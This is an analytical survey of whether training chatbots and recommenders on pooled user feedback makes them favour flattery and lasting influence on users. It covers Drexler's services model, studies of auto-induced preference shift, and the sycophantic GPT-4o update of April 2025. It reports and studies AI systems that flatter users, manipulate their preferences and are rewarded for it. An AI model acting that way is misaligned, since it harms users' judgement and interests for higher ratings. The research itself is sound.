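Composer appears to meet all four conditions, including strong selection, since the rate of editing was falling far enough that Cursor had to intervene. A general chatbot meets the first three when its developer repeatedly trains on ratings of its responses. The fourth is harder to judge because companies rarely disclose how much weight they give those ratings.

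### Six hard cases

Applying the conditions to other systems shows where they need refinement.

| System | Shared weights | Common score | Outputs influence later data | Strength of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it learns from silence | Often strong |
| Phone keyboard with federated learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people accept suggestions | Probably modest |
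| Recommender updated within minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often strong |
| Separate adapter for each user | No | No, each user has a separate total | Yes, within one user's data | Limited by one person's data |
| Frozen model chosen by A/B test | Yes | Yes | Only if tests repeat | Weak per test |
| Frozen model with a shared memory | Yes, but feedback doesn't change them | Only if a score determines which notes stay | Yes, if users' reactions update the notes | Varies |

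A spam filter learns from people who report junk or rescue a message from the junk folder. Suppose its training data count every message left in that folder as correctly classified. Few people check the folder, so wrongly hidden messages often stay there and count as correct. The filter's outputs then influence its own score, much as Composer's broken tool calls once avoided a penalty by going unscored. The developer can largely remove this influence by asking people to label a random sample of all incoming mail. Without that precaution, a spam filter may well be a cross-user optimizer. That conclusion is fairly mild because the filter can only move messages between two folders.

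Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. For a phone keyboard, each phone computes a change to the model from what its owner types and sends only that change to a server, which averages the changes. If each phone takes one small step, the average is Σ_u w_u ∇J_u, where J_u is the score on user u's data. This is exactly the gradient of the pooled objective, and with several steps per phone it is approximately the same. Keeping Ana's messages on her phone may protect her privacy, but her keyboard and Ben's still learn from each other's typing. If Ana accepts the suggestion "sounds good", that becomes evidence for suggesting it to Ben.

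A video recommender that updates within minutes is the clearest case of a learning loop that counts as a single optimizer. It learns from clicks or viewing time, and its recommendations determine which videos people can click. It may treat each viewer differently while using weights shaped by everyone's behaviour. It doesn't need language or planning, so a definition of "optimizer" that requires planning would exclude it, even though it could recover from a disturbance much faster than a chatbot that changes every ten weeks.

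An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a larger model. If every user has a separate adapter and the main model stays frozen, one user's corrections never reach another user's assistant. The assistants may still become alike, because if most people reward flattery, each adapter can learn it independently. To distinguish this from pooled learning, a developer could alter the feedback from half the users and check whether the other half's assistants change. Each adapter also learns from only one user's feedback, so unlike a pooled system, it can't reliably pick up an effect as small as one extra thumbs-up per thousand sessions.

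A developer can also let users influence a model without training on their reactions, by building two checkpoints, offering each to some users and keeping the one users prefer. Each choice transmits at most one bit of information from users to the product, so ten choices transmit at most ten bits, enough to select one of 1,024 possibilities. That could settle an assistant's tone or typical response length, but it couldn't specify a complicated strategy unless the candidates already contained one. If the developer builds each new pair from the previous winner, the tests form a loop through which users shape the model, even if it is frozen during every session.

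Requiring shared weights is too narrow, because users can also share memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes external memory as keeping everything that persists outside the weights. Ana's private notes affect only her own sessions, but suppose a company inserts tips from a common library into everyone's sessions and deletes those that lead to poor ratings. In π(y | x, θ), the weights θ stay fixed while the context x changes for everybody, so feedback still moves shared behaviour towards a higher score. The condition should therefore require a shared state that feedback can change, whether weights or notes. Notes have the practical advantage that staff can read and delete them.

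### Drexler's case for separate services

The four conditions concern pooled learning as a possible source of unified behaviour, whereas Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* presents it as an ordinary way to build better services. Drexler opposes the assumption that highly capable AI must be a single agent pursuing its own goals. In his alternative, comprehensive AI services, many systems perform bounded tasks, including developing new services.

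Drexler's main example of pooled learning is a fleet of self-driving cars. If N cars pool what they encounter, they gather experience N times faster than one car would. A thousand cars on the road around the clock would collect a year of driving experience in under nine hours. Training costs per car also fall to 1/N of the total. If engineers promptly fix the cause of each new error, the chance that any particular car encounters that error is at most about 1/N. The developer can also test improved software before sending it to the fleet. Drexler concludes that cars learning only from their own experience couldn't compete.

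The engineering argument is persuasive, and it helps to explain why companies want to learn from their users. But N times as much experience makes an estimate only about √N times more precise, as in the thumbs-up calculation. Pooling also speeds up the learning of whatever the score rewards, so it can reinforce a flattering habit sooner as well as expose a coding error sooner. The 1/N bound applies only to errors that somebody recognises and fixes.

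Drexler then argues that reinforcement-learning systems don't seek reward. They run agents, record the results and use reward to adjust the next version. Collecting rewards uses training resources and brings the system no benefit. The idea of individual reward applies even less well when agents pool their experience, because each copy learns from the others and may take actions that lower its own reward but help the training. Rewards also aren't necessarily amounts of a single good. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, researchers had to adjust the scores separately because the games used incompatible scales.

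These points count against describing J as something that a chatbot or training server wants, but J can still give updates a direction. Once developers have given each measure a weight, as Han and colleagues did for Meta's chatbot, the training program can follow the gradient of the total, whether or not the total represents anything anyone values.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals make the same subgoals useful, including survival and acquiring resources. Drexler argues that such subgoals offer no benefit to a system with a bounded task, such as translating a sentence, but he accepts that a whole economy of services may still tend towards them. He calls these tendencies tropisms, by analogy with plants that grow towards light, and attributes them to local incentives. Companies keep useful software running and replace software that breaks, so the software that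 remains tends to be good at avoiding removal, without any program having to plan for its own survival.

He compares a belief in the "will" of such a system with a belief in the will of an ecosystem or an economy. The comparison may be useful, but it doesn't make the system equivalent to an agent. He also warns against showing only that a system has tendencies and then attributing to it all the properties of a rational agent. The definition of a cross-user optimizer avoids this mistake because it concerns only the direction of change, not intentions.

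Drexler similarly expects collusion to be fragile among many systems with different histories, knowledge and roles, and easier among systems with shared histories and objectives. Collusion is difficult for separate sessions of one chatbot because they are numerous and can't observe one another. But they are also nearly identical, so they lack the diversity that much of his proposed protection depends on. Even without collusion, an update loop can train the same habit into every session.

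Drexler does not claim that separating the levels makes training safe. He calls it obvious that reinforcement learning could drive "perverse behavior on a large scale". In his example, a system that can read and write on the internet learns to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He adds that developers can collapse the distinctions between levels. Elsewhere he warns that coupled services may develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, because there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. He also expects AI services that please the people they harm. A loop that collects reactions, changes a model and releases it with little human review would remove some of the separation his argument relies on.

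### His restatement and his critics

Drexler returned to these arguments in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026). In people, learning and competence develop together, but AI developers can separate them by training a model and then deploying it with its weights frozen. He writes that learning can be collective while remaining auditable, filtered and divided into parts. A model may represent goals and pursue them during a task, but its own survival isn't part of the training objective. He still lists reward hacking, deception and misuse among the real risks, but treats them as problems for engineers and governments to address, not inevitable results of high capability.

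Developers can filter feedback, as Jin and colleagues did, divide it into parts, as Li and colleagues proposed, or open the process to outside audit. Pooled learning includes none of these protections unless developers choose to add them.

Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2025) contrasts the survival pressure on whole organisms with selection in machine learning, which acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* uses this distinction to argue that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving people, because its future propagation doesn't depend on successful deception the way the spread of a moth's deceptive wing pattern does.

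That holds if the developer ignores users' reactions. Praise during a chat doesn't change the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes, but it can still be used in later training. If false reassurance gets more thumbs-ups than an honest answer, the next checkpoint may offer such reassurance more often, even though the session that gave it gains nothing. How far the habit spreads then does depend on how well it worked on users. This example contradicts Boudry's conclusion but not Drexler's premise, because selection is still acting on parameters.

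*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers who build machines for a purpose, because developers reward outputs without knowing what internal structures will produce them. *The Selfish Machine* reports a broader argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that AI systems already undergo natural selection through competition among corporations and militaries. Drexler's tropisms are compatible with this kind of selection. The disagreement is over whether selection will mainly preserve useful services or favour traits that people would not choose.

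The reviewer of Flint's essay challenges the services model more directly, arguing that agency can arise in systems that nobody designed as agents, and would be hard to prevent in any system powerful enough to change the world's course. Drexler, by contrast, thinks agency depends on tasks and design choices. Examples of current bounded services can't settle the disagreement, because the reviewer's claim is about much more capable systems.

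Commercial pressure may also make feedback loops more common. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that companies lack the data for models to practise most economic tasks and can't simulate all of it, because some exists only once real customers make choices. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half the programming submissions that automated graders had accepted in one benchmark. Reed presents his argument as partly a guess, and future models may need less practice than he expects. If he is right, companies will have strong reasons to improve their models by training them on data from deployment, and a model's outputs will then influence its later training.

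### Which disagreements predict different behaviour

Some of these disputes are about words. Hubinger and colleagues would call the training program the optimizer, while Flint would examine the program together with the model and its users. Both accounts allow the same prediction about what happens if Cursor increases the penalty for a rejected suggestion. Someone could call an update loop an agent because it learns, or call its tendencies a will, without predicting any new behaviour. Dovetail, a group that studies agent theory, acknowledges that the terminology of optimization hasn't settled.

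Other disagreements can be tested. A developer could remove a rewarded habit from a checkpoint, continue training on feedback, and see whether the habit returns. It should return if selection is strong enough, but it won't if feedback is too noisy or other training signals are too strong.

Stopping the updates would test whether the model has its own objective or only the loop is optimizing. If it's only the loop, the model will keep its existing habits but won't learn new ways to raise the pooled score. A model with its own objective could keep pursuing it with frozen weights, including in situations that never arose in training, so it might be dangerous even after the developer cut off all user feedback.

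Drexler and his critics also disagree about what stronger training will do. Drexler expects it to be able to suppress actions and plans that don't serve a bounded task, because they waste resources. His critics expect it to produce structures and behaviour that developers didn't foresee. Training encouraged Composer's questions and a changed reward curbed them, which is compatible with both expectations. A more informative test would be to increase the amount of training while leaving a flawed reward unchanged, then check whether the model's unrequested actions become rarer or more elaborate.

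## Whether the loop can favour effects that outlast a session

An assistant's reply may teach Ben enough to attempt a larger website next week, or leave him unable to maintain the one he has. Both are cross-session effects, meaning changes in a user or the world that last beyond one session and alter later feedback. An update loop could cause such effects by accident, as almost any widely used product does. It would be a more powerful and more worrying optimizer if it favoured them, so that a habit of the assistant's became more common because of how it affected people between conversations.

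### The argument and its weakest premise

The loop can favour effects that outlast a session if sessions change users, changed users give different feedback, and training, or some later choice between models, credits the model for that difference. Behaviour that changes users in ways that raise later scores will then spread.

There is reasonable evidence that sessions change users. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who compared 11 models and ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Affirming replies changed participants' judgements of responsibility and their intentions to make amends, yet participants preferred those replies. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues,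 2026) cites research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about. A cross-session effect must also last until the user's next rating, which is harder to establish.

The premise that people's ratings depend on what they want and believe is fairly safe. It is harder to predict whether a change in those wants and beliefs will raise or lower the ratings. If Ben comes to rely on the assistant, he may forgive its mistakes, or he may expect more of it and complain sooner.

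The premise about credit is the weakest. An update is myopic if it gives credit only for results within the current session. Cursor's accept-or-reject reward for Tab comes close to this.

To see what a myopic update leaves out, suppose that Ben has two sessions. His reactions give scores r₁ and r₂, and the first response, y₁, may have changed what he wants by the time of the second session. The gradient of his total expected score is

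E[r₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x₁, θ)] + E[r₂ ∇log π(y₂ | x₂, θ)] + E[r₂ ∇log π(y₁ | x₁, θ)].

A session-by-session program computes only the terms that pair each score with the response from the same session. It omits the term that pairs Ben's second score with the first response, which is the only term that could credit that response for changing him. To include that term, the developer would have to link Ben's sessions and treat his later satisfaction as partly a result of the earlier response.

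### Choosing checkpoints on longer-run results

Credit for lasting effects can return when a developer compares whole checkpoints. Suppose that behaviour A earns approval in 70% of sessions, and 50% of users return after each session. Behaviour B earns approval in 65% of sessions, and 60% of users return. Scoring each session separately favours A. But if a fraction q of users return every time, a user has 1/(1 − q) sessions on average. With an approval rate of a, the expected number of approvals per user is

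a / (1 − q).

This gives 0.70/0.50 = 1.40 approvals per user for A and 0.65/0.40 = 1.625 for B. A developer who tries each behaviour on a separate group of users and keeps the checkpoint with more approvals per user will therefore pick B. With about 1,100 users in each group, the difference would be four standard errors if approving and returning are independent.

These figures don't show why people return to B. The assistant may have taught Ben to attempt harder projects or left him with code he can't maintain alone, and selection on the total would favour either effect.

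Returning users supply more data, but that alone doesn't reward B for having kept them. If each group starts with 1,000 people, A's users will have about 2,000 sessions and B's about 2,500. In an average over sessions, the extra 500 make the estimate for B slightly more precise, but A still wins by 70% to 65%. The extra sessions also give the people who stayed with B a larger share w_u of the data for later training, so their feedback counts for more.

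Some training methods can favour the behaviour that brings more users back, even if nobody measures retention. If the developer trains a model to imitate every approved response, the training data will contain about 1,400 examples of A and 1,625 of B. B started with half of the users but now supplies about 54% of the examples. This happens only because each person stayed with one behaviour. If a single model switched between A and B at random from session to session, each would occur in half of all sessions however many people returned, and approved examples of A would outnumber those of B by 70 to 65.

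A developer can also make a session's reward depend directly on later events, such as whether the user came back the next day or kept the code for a month. Whether an update is myopic therefore depends on which later events the company's data pipeline links to the session.

### An outer loop around a myopic learner

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer selection step can bring out behaviour that the training inside it does not favour. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a good collision warning makes drivers brake and so makes its own prediction false. The researchers worried about cases such as a recommender that becomes more accurate by making its users more predictable.

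In their terminology, an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if, with unlimited training, the learner would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

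| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers trained learners only on the current reward, so they wanted them to defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it means giving up some reward now to improve the situation in which the next reward arrives. A chatbot would do the same if it gave up a little approval today to make a user easier to please tomorrow.

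Learners with ordinary training almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners in large populations often cooperated, although training between selection steps still used only the current reward.

The table shows why. In a population of cooperators, a learner that switches to defecting earns ½ once and then −½ on every later step, while the others keep earning 0. A selection step right after the switch may copy the defector, but later selection steps tend to remove it and its copies.

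More surprisingly, the learners could cooperate even when selection took place after every step and used only the reward on that step. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it tends to be in a good situation that it created. Selection can therefore favour cooperation without measuring anything over a longer period.

Two further experiments separated this mechanism from long-term scoring. When the outer loop maximized total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, had no outer loop but still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without a specially chosen starting point, however, Q-learning always learned to defect.

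For chatbots, the correlation means that a developer can credit a checkpoint for its long-term influence on users without using any long-term measure. If each candidate checkpoint keeps its own users for a month, their ratings on the last day reflect a month of exposure to it. Comparing only that day's sessions could therefore favour a checkpoint whose earlier replies had made people easier to please.

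A prediction task gave similar results. The best guess for each of two random numbers was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next step. Such a guess adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces later error. Ordinary training kept the guesses at zero, while population-based training with many learners often did not.

This applies more strongly to a commercial chatbot the more often its developer selects between versions of the model. Population-based training can copy and discard sets of weights hundreds of times in one run. A company that chooses between two candidate models every ten weeks applies the same kind of selection pressure, but far less of it.

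### A simulated news service, and a remedy that failed there

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. When a user was shown an article in the top position, that type of user became more interested in its topic. Users who liked the top article became more likely to use the service again. A small neural network learned to predict what users would click, either with ordinary training or with selection for accuracy among a population of 20 learners.

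Over 20 trials, selection improved the predictions faster. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests ended up further from where they started. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

The experiment shows that selection for accuracy alone can increase how much recommendations change users, but this held only for fairly good learners. Among learners with accuracy below 60%, users changed less under selection than under ordinary training. The experiment can't show that recommendations change users in reality, because the researchers built that effect into the simulation.

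The researchers proposed context swapping to remove the incentive. This method rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that gives up reward now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction task, swapping brought behaviour close to that of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. It did not work in the news simulation, where users changed about as fast and as far as before, and swapping mainly hampered learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues believe the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the audience become different from one another, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

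For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to assign every user to a random checkpoint at the start of each session. In the example with A and B, users whom B had persuaded to return would be as likely to get A as B. Both checkpoints would receive the same number of sessions, and A would win because of its higher approval.

But swapping only removes one candidate's advantage over another. If all the candidates make people a little more dependent, they all get users who are more dependent, and the comparison doesn't penalize this. Swapping also has no effect once a single checkpoint serves everyone, because Ana and Ben get the same weights however the system assigns them. A developer who then compared this month's ratings with last month's might credit the new checkpoint for changes in users that earlier checkpoints had caused.

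### Why short-term scoring is not enough

Keeping all scoring myopic would give developers only partial protection against the problem, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They treat a person's preferences as something an AI system can change, and say that a system influences someone if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

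A longer horizon (the period over which rewards count) makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take several steps. It also allows more time for later rewards to make up for an early loss. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system shows conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first dislikes them and scores this at −100. He then becomes a believer and scores each later instance at 100, so the total reward turns positive at the third step. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximizes total reward will influence someone once its horizon is long enough, provided the average reward available after influencing them is higher than the best available without influence.

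A system that optimizes only for the next click chooses clickbait. A longer horizon helps because it includes the later clicks lost when users lose trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Ratings create a further difficulty because people give them after reading the reply. If a reply wins Ben over by flattering him or hiding a flaw, and he then rates it highly, a myopic update credits the reply for that. His changed opinion may last for weeks, so training can cause a cross-session effect without any cross-session credit. However, a strictly myopic update gives no more credit to lasting influence than to influence that wears off before his next visit.

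### Retraining on people the model has changed

Users can also change a lot when the loop doesn't reward influencing them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually retrain a model when it stops fitting new data, and the new version changes the data again.

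Let D(θ) be the data that arise when a model with weights θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or error, of those weights on an example z. Retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θₜ).

The next weights are the ones with the lowest average loss on data that the current model helped produce. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the weights already in use.

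Suppose θ measures how flattering an assistant is, and people who had never used it would want a level of 1 on average. Using the assistant changes that average to 1 + 0.5θ, and each retraining sets θ to the level users currently want. Starting from 0, θ goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and eventually settles at 2. Users then want 2 and get 2, so the average error is zero and the model looks unbiased. Yet the assistant is twice as flattering as people would have wanted without its influence. The developer could not detect this from usage data, because everyone in the data has used the assistant.

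Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the weights, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. In the flattery example, ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable point, 2, halves with each retraining. If users' preferences moved by 1.2 for each unit of flattery, the sequence would start 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and grow without limit.

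Retraining may also never settle if people react abruptly to changes in the model. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the model's parameter θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining switches θ between 0 and 1 forever.

In all these cases, each round of retraining treats the latest data as fixed, even though a different model would have produced different data. Another example in the paper shows what would happen if training accounted for this. A model predicts the flip of a biased coin, and the prediction shifts the bias. The coin's own bias has strength μ, and the model's influence has strength ε. Without that influence, the best weight would be μ. Repeated retraining leads to μ/(1 − ε), while minimizing the error with the influence included leads to μ/(1 − 2ε).

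If both μ and ε are 0.2, these weights are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33. With a weight of 0.25, the model gives the likelier side a probability of 75%, which is its true probability. With 0.33, the model predicts 83%, but the true probability is only about 77%. The exaggerated prediction still has a lower average error because it makes the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict. Retraining without credit for influence therefore shifts the coin somewhat and ends with accurate predictions, while full credit shifts it further and favours somewhat inaccurate predictions.

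Large language models don't meet the conditions of the original theorem, which requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction as the weights change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) requires this curvature only with respect to the model's predictions, and shows that retraining can approach a stable classifier even when the set of possible models isn't convex. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a wider class of problems. Neither paper shows that the stable point is a good one. In the flattery example, averaging in older data would change the assistant's path, but it would still end at 2.

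### Evidence on shifting preferences

Some of the evidence on recommenders comes from real people. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which a single exposure to a news story made people more likely to believe it, and a study in which a recommender offered its users a narrower range of items over time. These findings support the premise that recommendations change people, or at least what people see, but they provide little evidence about whether training gives a system credit for the change.

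In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined credit assignment directly, but in a simulation. They trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another for total engagement over a series of recommendations. Simulated users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a system could raise engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

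The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. But the long-horizon recommender's recommendations were worth only −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, compared with 1.99 for the myopic recommender's. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

In that 2022 work, Carroll and colleagues also added two terms to the training objective. One judged recommendations by users' original preferences, and the other by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Long-horizon engagement then fell to 5.28, while value measured by original preferences rose to 6.21. They had designed the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such unwanted influence occurs in practice.

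More recently, Wei and colleagues studied a loop in which a generative model and its users change together. The model offers several candidates, and a simulated user tends to pick those that match their current preferences. The developer trains the next model on the picks, and the user's preferences then move slightly towards the new model's average output. If the developer trains only on picked outputs, any kind of output that starts with a large enough lead takes over, and preferences shift to match it. With enough outside reference data in every round, the model and its users end up in the same state regardless of where they started.

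In an experiment with an image generator, users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplane images from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who preferred cats drove the same generator towards cats. When reference images made up 90% of each training batch, the ten image classes kept roughly equal shares in both cases.

The image experiment provides limited evidence about users whose preferences change, because the simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, or at most about 18% over the whole experiment. Repeated selection for an almost constant taste probably explains most of the collapse.

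The theorem's condition on reference data is also far stricter than the experiment suggests is necessary. Even if users chose almost at random, reference data would have to make up more than five-sixths of the total. For the sharp preferences in the experiment, less than one part in ten billion could come from users' picks, yet the generator remained stable with 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds describe the worst case.

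They also ran the loop on news text with GPT-2, an early language model, again using a formula in place of real users. Like retraining in the flattery example, their loop lets preferences drift but gives the model no credit for changing them. The manipulation reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* is evidence about whether training gives such credit. Whether the influence lasts, and whether training favours it for lasting, are separate questions.

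A company that already runs A/B tests could test this on a deployed chatbot. It would create two sets of candidate checkpoints and select within each set by the same measure of approval per session. Users in the first set would keep the same checkpoint throughout, while those in the second would get a random one every session. If cross-session credit has a noticeable effect, the checkpoints selected from the first set should change people more than those selected from the second. The company would have to measure that change outside the chatbot, for instance by surveying users and a comparison group without access. It would also have to knowingly expose some people to the influence it was trying to measure.

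## Selection for approval and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users' approval changing a general chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI later wrote that the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault in one set of weights could reach a very large number of people at once.

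### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI had several improvements ready for the update, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Its engineers combined them in slightly different ways to make many candidate models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff kept the handful of candidates that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then offered those to some users in A/B tests. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

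The offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before deployment measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The only warning came from people whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it felt. According to OpenAI, some of them said its behaviour seemed slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

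OpenAI released HH anyway because the people who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the model. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

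This version was popular in testing, so the strong reaction against it is a little puzzling. One possible explanation is that an A/B test measures average preferences, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority. Another is that people could compare examples online after the release, and a compliment is probably less appealing when everyone else is getting it too. Neither explanation has much direct evidence.

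The rollback removed the extreme sycophancy that users had exposed within two days, but a milder form remained. It restored GG, a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

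Their investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. It would be wrong to attribute all of these cases to the April update, because the reporting describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, while HH served the public for only a few days. The reporting also doesn't trace individual conversations back to training on ratings.

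OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes make it easier for staff to reject a bad model, but OpenAI did not promise to stop using ratings as a reward.

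### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI could establish from its own records that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that its tests had not covered sycophancy, and that its managers had given positive user data more weight than testers' doubts. It was less certain why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes, although beneficial when tested individually, may have contributed when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

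Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from teams at OpenAI, who examined what had gone into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account gives the weight of the ratings or compares models trained with and without them.

The explanation is plausible because a small change in weighting can reverse the direction of training. Suppose that the total score is

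R = (1 − λ)P + λT,

where P is the primary reward, T is the reward from ratings and λ is the share given to ratings. If a flattering remark lowers P by 0.2 and raises T by 0.6, it increases the total only when 0.6λ is greater than 0.2(1 − λ), which means when λ is above 25%. At 20%, training discourages the remark. At 30%, training encourages it, although users' tastes and the primary reward are exactly the same as before.

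Similar arithmetic could explain why separate tests missed the problem. Suppose flattery starts with a net disadvantage of 0.10 and three changes each reduce it by 0.04. Flattery is still at a disadvantage after any one or two changes, but all three together give it an advantage of 0.02. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

Ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had seen users' saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they broadly increased it. Fortune (2025) reported a claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator that the system prompt had included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". If he was right, the problem came partly from the context x and partly from the weights θ. OpenAI said that its Sunday night prompt change mitigated much of the harm, which is consistent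 with his claim but doesn't confirm it, because a prompt can suppress behavior that an earlier prompt didn't cause.

OpenAI's two statements also leave it unclear how much ratings had influenced earlier versions such as GG. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of the ways it teaches its models, but in the second it calls the data an additional reward signal introduced with this update.

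If the published accounts are right, users' approval affected the update twice. During training, it influenced which responses became more likely, and in the A/B tests it helped decide which candidate the public received. Test users couldn't have taught HH to flatter people, but they could favour a candidate that training had already made more flattering.

The A/B tests also measured whether people came back, so they could select for lasting influence on users, as happened in simulations by Krueger and colleagues. But there is no evidence that HH won by changing people. They may have come back because they enjoyed using it.

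### How people rate a reply that takes their side

A rating records how a reply seems to one person, usually soon after they read it. It can't reflect facts the person doesn't know or consequences that haven't happened yet, and it leaves out the views of anyone else the reply affects. For example, a user who asks for advice about a quarrel may enjoy hearing that they were right while the other person is still waiting for an apology.

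Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this situation in the three experiments mentioned earlier. The first two used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

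The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
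| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although they gave higher ratings to advisers they were told were human.

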